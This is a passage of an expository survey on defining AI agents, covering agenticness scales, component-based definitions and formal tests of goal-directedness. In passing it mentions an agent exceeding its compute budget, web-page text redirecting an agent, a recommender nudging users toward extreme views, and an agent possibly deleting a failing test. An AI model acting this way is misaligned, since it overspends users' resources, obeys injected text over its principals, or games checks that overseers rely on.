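The second requirement is the hardest for DQN to meet. Bent wants goals that adapt "rather than having fixed optimization targets", but a classic RL agent has a fixed target, because the reward function in an ordinary MDP stays the same however long the agent learns. Taken literally, this wording excludes DQN, the can-collecting robot and most other learners that RL researchers have called agents for decades. Bent's definition could even exclude both NeurIPS systems that Bent starts from, because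 the hide-and-seek learners are trained by RL, and a group of language models that only returns a medical decision may not change its environment in any lasting way.

On a more generous reading, the main goal can stay fixed as long as the system adapts how it pursues that goal. Bent's stock-control example supports this, because the system keeps its core goal of managing inventory efficiently. The vacuum, whose single objective is cleaning, also fits the definition only on this reading. DQN's fixed target would then be acceptable, but Bent also requires planning and "not just optimization". DQN chooses one action at a time and never works out a sequence of moves. Still, digging a tunnel in Breakout takes many moves that are rewarded only later, and under Bent's definition this could count as either a multi-step strategy or the product of optimisation.

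Bent's treatment of learning is also uneven. Learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum counts as an agent although it can't learn. Yet Bent gives a lack of learning as one reason for excluding static expert systems. The exclusion doesn't need this reason, since MYCIN, for example, changed nothing in its environment directly and so fails the first requirement.

Whether the coding agent meets this requirement depends on what "interactions" means. If each tool call is an interaction, the agent meets it, because the harness resends the record of the run every time. If an interaction is a whole session, an agent that starts afresh each morning may not meet it, unless its notes or the files it edited the day before count as its representation of the environment. Bent recognises that language models with tools are an edge case and that two systems with similar designs can be classified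 differently.

The scales work better than the requirements. Suppose a threshold rating counts as 1, an intermediate rating as 2 and anything lower as 0. On a generous rating, DQN in training and the vacuum would both score 6, although DQN is strongest at learning and the vacuum can't learn at all. Five separate ratings show this difference, which the word "agent" and a single "agenticness" score would both hide.

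The ratings describe how sophisticated a system is, not how much effect it has in the real world. Bent rates the Smallville characters as intermediate or better on every scale, well above the vacuum, although they affect only a simulated town and the vacuum cleans a real floor. The ratings are also judgements, since nobody has yet built a test to measure them. Bent recommends that authors and benchmark developers specify which dimensions they are dealing with, and to what degree. This recommendation doesn't depend on the details, so a researcher could follow it while rejecting all three requirements.

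### Other scales

Bent's scales build on earlier ones. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a scale in 2023, as did Chan and colleagues in a paper on the harms of increasingly agentic systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed a governance framework in 2025.

| Scale | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution |
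| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality |
| Bent | Environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, autonomy |

All four scales include something about goals and something about acting without a person's help. Their other dimensions reflect each scale's purpose. "Underspecification", in Chan and colleagues' scale, means that the designer says what to achieve but not how. DQN rates highly on this because nobody told it to dig a tunnel, though Bent's requirements may exclude it as an agent. "Directness of impact" concerns whether a person stands between the system's decision and its effect, which matters to anyone studying harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "generality" separates DQN, which had to learn each game from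 scratch, from a coding agent that can work on almost any program. Adaptability is a dimension for Shavit and colleagues and learning is one for Bent, but neither of the other scales lists them separately, so the old disagreement over whether an agent must learn remains.

Some of these dimensions describe how people use a system as well as how it works. Shavit and colleagues define agenticness partly by "limited direct supervision". When a Claude Code user stops approving each command, the system becomes more agentic on this scale, even though the model and its tools stay the same. A regulator may find this sensible, because unsupervised use is riskier, but it is inconvenient for a benchmark developer, who has no single rating to publish for the product. IMDA separates action-space from autonomy, which handles this problem better than a combined score would.

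### Goal, policy generator, memory and environment

Another approach is to list an agent's parts. Recent attempts to do this use similar mathematics. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sees "growing agreement" on the basic structure of a language-model agent and writes it as

A = ⟨S, O, M, T, π⟩

where S is the set of states, O the set of observations, M the memory, T the set of actions or tools, and π the policy. This is precise, but it doesn't narrow the word much. DQN fits if M holds the last four frames and T contains the joystick actions. A thermostat fits with an empty memory. The list also has no place for a goal, so the developer's request to fix a test would have to go in with the observations or the memory.

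Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, puts the goal first. An agent has four parts, (G, Π, M, E):

- G, a goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change;
- Π, a policy generator, which determines courses of action while the agent runs;
- M, a memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour;
- E, an environment interface, consisting of the available actions and the observations the agent can receive.

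Foster's slogan is that a process executes a program, whereas an agent pursues a goal. The distinction depends mostly on Π, the policy generator. An ordinary policy exists before the system meets any particular situation, but a policy generator produces a course of action in response to the goal, using whatever tools and information are available. For example, when a coding agent is asked to fix a delivery charge, no plan for that job exists yet, so the model has to work out which file to read and what each tool will do.

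Foster's main example of a non-agent is a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages other software running on a group of servers. The operator compares the software's actual state with the desired one and, if they differ, applies a known correction. It runs continuously, without supervision, in a changing environment, but a developer fixed its policy in advance. It works like a thermostat, and Foster's definition excludes both. The definition also excludes a language model that answers a single prompt, because the model has no memory and pursues no goal across interactions.

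RL agents are harder to place. Foster arranges systems along a continuum, from fixed procedures through parameterised policies and planners to open-ended policy generators, and reserves "agency" for the far end. A trained DQN seems to belong with the parameterised policies because its mapping from screens to actions is complete before the game starts, though its behaviour may surprise its designers. Foster acknowledges that a language model with fixed weights is also a fixed function. But people can describe an unfamiliar goal and unfamiliar tools to it, and it can still put together a course of action. The definition turns this difference in generality into a yes-or-no condition, at a point that Foster doesn't specify. The robot arm with a goal-conditioned policy, for instance, takes a new goal as an input but can respond only with the kinds of movement it has practised.

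This narrowing has a practical purpose. Engineers can inspect and test a fixed policy before they release it, but if the system generates its policy as it runs, they can only test the generator. Foster traces several failures of current systems to this run-time generation. In one, an agent responds to a fault by buying computing resources, and the cost becomes visible only after the agent has exceeded its budget. In another, text on a web page redirects an agent because the agent reads the page with the same machinery it uses to read its instructions. None of this applies to a thermostat or to DQN, which gives a systems engineer good reason to want a word that excludes them but is a weaker reason for an RL researcher to give the word up.

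Foster describes the four parts as a conceptual decomposition and leaves a formal model to later work. Authority to act isn't one of them, because it belongs to the relationship between the agent and the person it acts for. For example, an agent may be able to delete a database without having permission to do so.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats the goal differently. It defines an agent by five operations: perception, state tracking, reasoning and deciding, action, and adapting to feedback. The goal applies to a particular run and isn't a component of the agent. The definition deliberately includes systems built from symbolic rules, RL or language models, as long as they interact with their environment in a loop to pursue a goal. It excludes single model calls and scripts that never revise their behaviour. Of three works from the same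 year, then, one leaves the goal out, one makes it part of the agent, and one treats it as an external condition. RL researchers have disagreed in much the same way over where to put the reward.

### Agentic and "agentive" systems

*Critique of Agent Model* (2026), a position paper by Eric Xing and collaborators, sets the most demanding standard. It compares systems on five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. It holds that genuine agency requires the structures behind all five to be inside the system. The paper calls a system "agentic" if its competence depends on workflows that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its capabilities arise from within.

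An agentive system doesn't necessarily choose its own ultimate goals. In the paper's proposed design, the system breaks goals into a hierarchy, runs simulations in a separately trained model of the world, and regulates its own behaviour, all under human oversight. An employee given a sales target still has to decide what to do, remember the plan and notice when it isn't working. An agentive system would presumably do the same with a goal from a user.

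The requirement for learning is especially strict. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), the paper calls for learning that is "continuous and endogenous", meaning the agent would update its own parameters from experience after release and also train on imagined experience. Today's coding agents usually run with fixed weights, so they fail this requirement, as does a trained DQN. DQN learned continuously during training, but from a reward its designers had chosen, and it had nothing resembling an identity.

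A standard this high does little to distinguish existing systems, since a router and a week-long coding run would both be called "agentic" rather than agents. The line between what is inside the system and what is outside it can also move, as it did between Voyager and the Gemini models that beat Minecraft, which relied less on surrounding code. But if that code counts as part of the system, Voyager was already setting its tasks internally.

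## Tests of whether a system is an agent

Several researchers have tried to replace lists of traits with a procedure that decides whether a system is an agent or scores how agent-like it is. Most of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people can explain the same system in different ways. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance predicts it from what the system's maker built it to do, and someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Dennett considered the intentional stance justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Treating Shoham's light switch as a cooperative agent doesn't help anyone who knows the wiring to predict its behaviour.

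### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

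0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice sends it to the side it didn't choose 75% of the time, because choosing left then usually takes it to the right.

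Similar experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it stands, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that changes each part of a causal model in turn, checks which other parts respond, and labels the decisions and goals. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes, which real mice don't do.

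The definition excludes things that are useful by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

It also excludes the thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold, making it colder. A designer who knew about the cooler would have reversed the rule, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat RL the same way. DQN's training process could adapt to a swapped joystick but its finished policy couldn't, so they count the training process as the agent, but generally not the finished policy. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

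The test can also expose influence that a designer has overlooked. A system that recommends content to win clicks may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people reacted differently to the recommendations. If the user model was built from records of past users, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own effect on people's opinions, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

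The algorithm gives wrong results when its assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share the same goal, it merges them into one agent. If an agent's action affects another agent's reward but not its own, the algorithm can fail to detect that agent.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, don't intervene at all. They compare two ways of explaining behaviour that has already happened. A "device" explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. Each kind of explanation starts with a probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

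P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, assigned to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's move could depend only on its previous move and on what was in front of it, but this allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent moved toward one of the balloons but occasionally made mistakes. The table gives −ln D and −ln G, so a lower number means a better explanation.

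| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely as the device explanation.

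These verdicts depend on which explanations the researchers allowed. Reaching a balloon was the only kind of goal they included, so running in circles could never count as a goal. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test classified it as a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, and then classified it clearly as an agent. The random path shows a different weakness, because the formula has to divide the probability between the agent and device explanations even though neither fits well.

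A thermostat is a borderline case on this test, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that picks moves without looking ahead. Describing its mechanism would mostly mean listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of what it does. This makes the network a good candidate for an agent even if its weights never change again, though Kenton and colleagues would generally judge it by its training instead.

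Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison uses only what a system actually did, so it may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The comparison also works poorly for very simple choices, because a single yes-or-no decision is already as short as any explanation of it.

### How much a supposed goal improves prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) sought to score goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They also found a problem in Kenton and colleagues' method, which requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms" but gives no rule for choosing them. The method can classify the same mouse as an agent if the labels are included and as a non-agent if they are left out.

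Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a utility function U. In outline,

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π_U(d | o) − log 1/n ) ]

Here d is a decision, o is what the system observes before making it, n is the number of options, and the sum covers all the decisions. The average is over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each decision, and the second measures how well a random guess would predict it.

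The policy π_U stands for a system that pursues U with some degree of competence. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. For a single decision, the probability of each option is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the option)

A β of 0 gives random choices, and a very large β gives nearly perfect ones. The "max" in the formula selects the β that best predicts the system.

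Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its supposed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which predicts a step towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the prediction is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because "cheese" predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the second mouse's score if this seems counterintuitive.

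Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal than success at a hard one. In a small grid with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 18.9 when the goal region was four squares long, because more policies reach the larger region by chance. The researchers also had a program search for the utility function that best explained the policy. The score under that function stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy was heading for the nearest squares of the region.

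If a test searches for a goal in this way, a thermostat stuck on "heat" would get the maximum score for pursuing the highest possible room temperature. MacDermott and colleagues limit this problem by choosing in advance which variables a goal may refer to. If a goal may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring how far a language model pursues the text it writes would be pointless. If the chosen variables leave out what the system really pursues, the score will be misleadingly low.

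The score also describes behaviour only in the situations observed. In CoinRun's training levels, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would predict the agent's moves about equally well. Telling them apart requires moving the coin, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help distinguish such goals.

The three tests disagree even about simple systems. Where the papers give no verdict, the table applies their definitions.

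| System | Kenton and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, but yes with its designer | Borderline | High score for a comfortable room |
| Thermostat stuck on "heat" | No | Borderline | Full marks, if "as hot as possible" is an allowed goal |
| Rock that blocks a pipe | No | Possibly an agent | Zero, if it has no options to choose between |
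| Go network with fixed weights | Generally no, but yes with its training | Agent | High score for winning |

### Ability and effort in language models

A system can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure only the second. Their score is

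GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five, each 5 to 10 cm high, and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. To find the best result the model's abilities allowed, the researchers first gave it the easier task of estimating the height of one block. They then simulated which blocks it would choose if it made errors of that size on all of them. Two random blocks give a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model's measuring ability would allow a 17 cm tower but it builds one of 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over the random average out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is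 0.75.

The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. In some versions, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared among the updates.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the results didn't rule it out. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower as instructed but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it.

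The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

The method assumes that a model puts at least as much effort into a small task as into a large one. It also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal rather than making too little effort. The scores are out of date, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies.

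The score also cannot establish that something is an agent. A working thermostat would presumably get 1, because it always does as well as it can.

### Comparing a model's moves with its own map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on habits such as "go right".

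Separate tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and went through the door in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the rest went towards the key. The model also favoured the key in a third test, collecting it 67% of the time when it lay, useless, on one of two equally short routes. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games, and that the prompt didn't fully override this.

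The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute, to find out how the model represented its surroundings. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from these numbers. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It was poor at finding walls and tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal. But its best guess at the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

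This rough map gives another way to judge a mistake. If the map puts the goal too far to the left, a step to the left may be wrong on the real grid but sensible on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. A test based on behaviour alone would have counted all the mistakes against the model's goal-directedness, but many may have come from an inaccurate map of the grid.

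That figure probably makes the model look better than it is. In open space, two of the four possible moves often bring it closer to the goal, so some mistakes would count as correct moves by chance even on a wrong map. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded grid (about 87% against 82.5%).

Another probe tested whether the model's planned moves could be decoded. It predicted the next move 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterward, but the map became harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's focus from its surroundings to its next step.

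A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's own position was different. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, not when they altered a single layer at the points the probes had read. The activations contain something like a map, but it isn't yet clear that the model uses it to choose its moves.

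### Agency relative to a frame

All of these tests require someone to choose variables, goals or explanations in advance. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid this. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that each depends on a prior choice. Together, these choices make up a "reference frame".

- **Boundary.** An agent must be distinct from its surroundings. But a person using a stick could count as one system with the stick or without it, and Jiang showed that moving an RL agent's boundary can change its optimal policy.
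- **Source of action.** An agent must cause its own actions, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Kenton and colleagues' method can identify such causes, but its answer depends on which variables are in the model. For example, some RL agents have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that evaluates them. The method finds two agents if the model describes them separately and one if it doesn't.
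- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might want exactly that, and a rock might want to convince everyone that it is a rock. Something else has to separate meaningful goals from silly ones.
- **Adaptation.** An agent must adjust its behaviour to its inputs. A fixed policy does this if any change in output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

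Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents.

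This condition is reasonable, but it still requires a frame. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also switches fully on or off. The difference presumably depends on whether the thermostat's current setting, on or off, counts as a memory, which somebody has to decide before classifying the device.

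The result still depends on the system once the frame is fixed, which weakens the objection. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. If an observer decides that adapting means recovering from a swapped joystick, experiments can show that a learning DQN adapts and a fixed one doesn't.

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument requires. We could choose a frame in which rocks have goals, but it wouldn't help us predict anything that physics can't. They mention predictive power, Dennett's criterion, as one possible way to choose between frames, but leave the question open. They also acknowledge that they have not formally defined a frame or proved their claim. Nobody can yet convert a judgment about agency from one frame to another, as physicists can with speed. Until someone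 can, the argument supports the modest rule that anyone who calls a system an agent should specify the frame.

### A language model with and without its harness

The coding agent that fixed the delivery charge shows what specifying the frame involves.

| Choice | A single call to the model | The model with its harness |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The network, with text going in and out | The network, the tools and the record of the run |
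| Source of action | It writes a request that another program carries out | It edits the file |
| Goal | Which text it tends to write | Whether the tests pass |
| Adaptation | Only to changes that the prompt describes | Also to changes it discovers during the run |

Suppose the editing tool has a fault that makes it add new lines without deleting the old ones. In a single call, the model gets no feedback on its edit, so it can't adapt unless the prompt mentions the fault. With the harness, it can read the file, find the old lines still there and try another command. The model and harness together would then pass an informal version of Kenton and colleagues' test.

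Whether the policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. If it means the fixed rule that maps the whole record to the next action, only the input has changed, because the weights are the same before and after. If it means how the system edits files in this run, the policy has changed. The same ambiguity applies to Kagan and colleagues' classes, since the record could be an input to a fixed rule or part of a rule that changes.

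Adaptation can also come from outside both frames. When Anthropic's coding agent kept getting relative file paths wrong, the engineers adapted by changing the tool. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent in that case included the engineers, just as the agent in the thermostat example included the thermostat's designer.

The harness also makes MacDermott and colleagues' measure more useful. Scoring the model on its own text is trivial, but the harness adds outcomes outside the text, such as whether the tests pass. Everitt and colleagues needed a simple loop for the same reason, since a model can only neglect to measure a block if something returns the measurements.

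In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn Kenton and colleagues' definition into a graded scale based on how a system generates actions, represents their consequences and adapts. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but has no model of consequences and can't adapt, so it has no place on the scale. A language model by itself adapts to its context but, in their view, has only learned correlations between prompts and responses. They argue that a system of models, tools and people can reason about causes better than any of its parts. Coding agents make this somewhat plausible, because they can make a change, run the tests and observe the effect.

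Which frame to use depends on the question. A developer who worries that the agent will delete a failing test needs a frame that includes the harness, because the model can't delete files without it. Arghal and colleagues wanted to know whether a network contained a map, so they needed a frame that included only the network.
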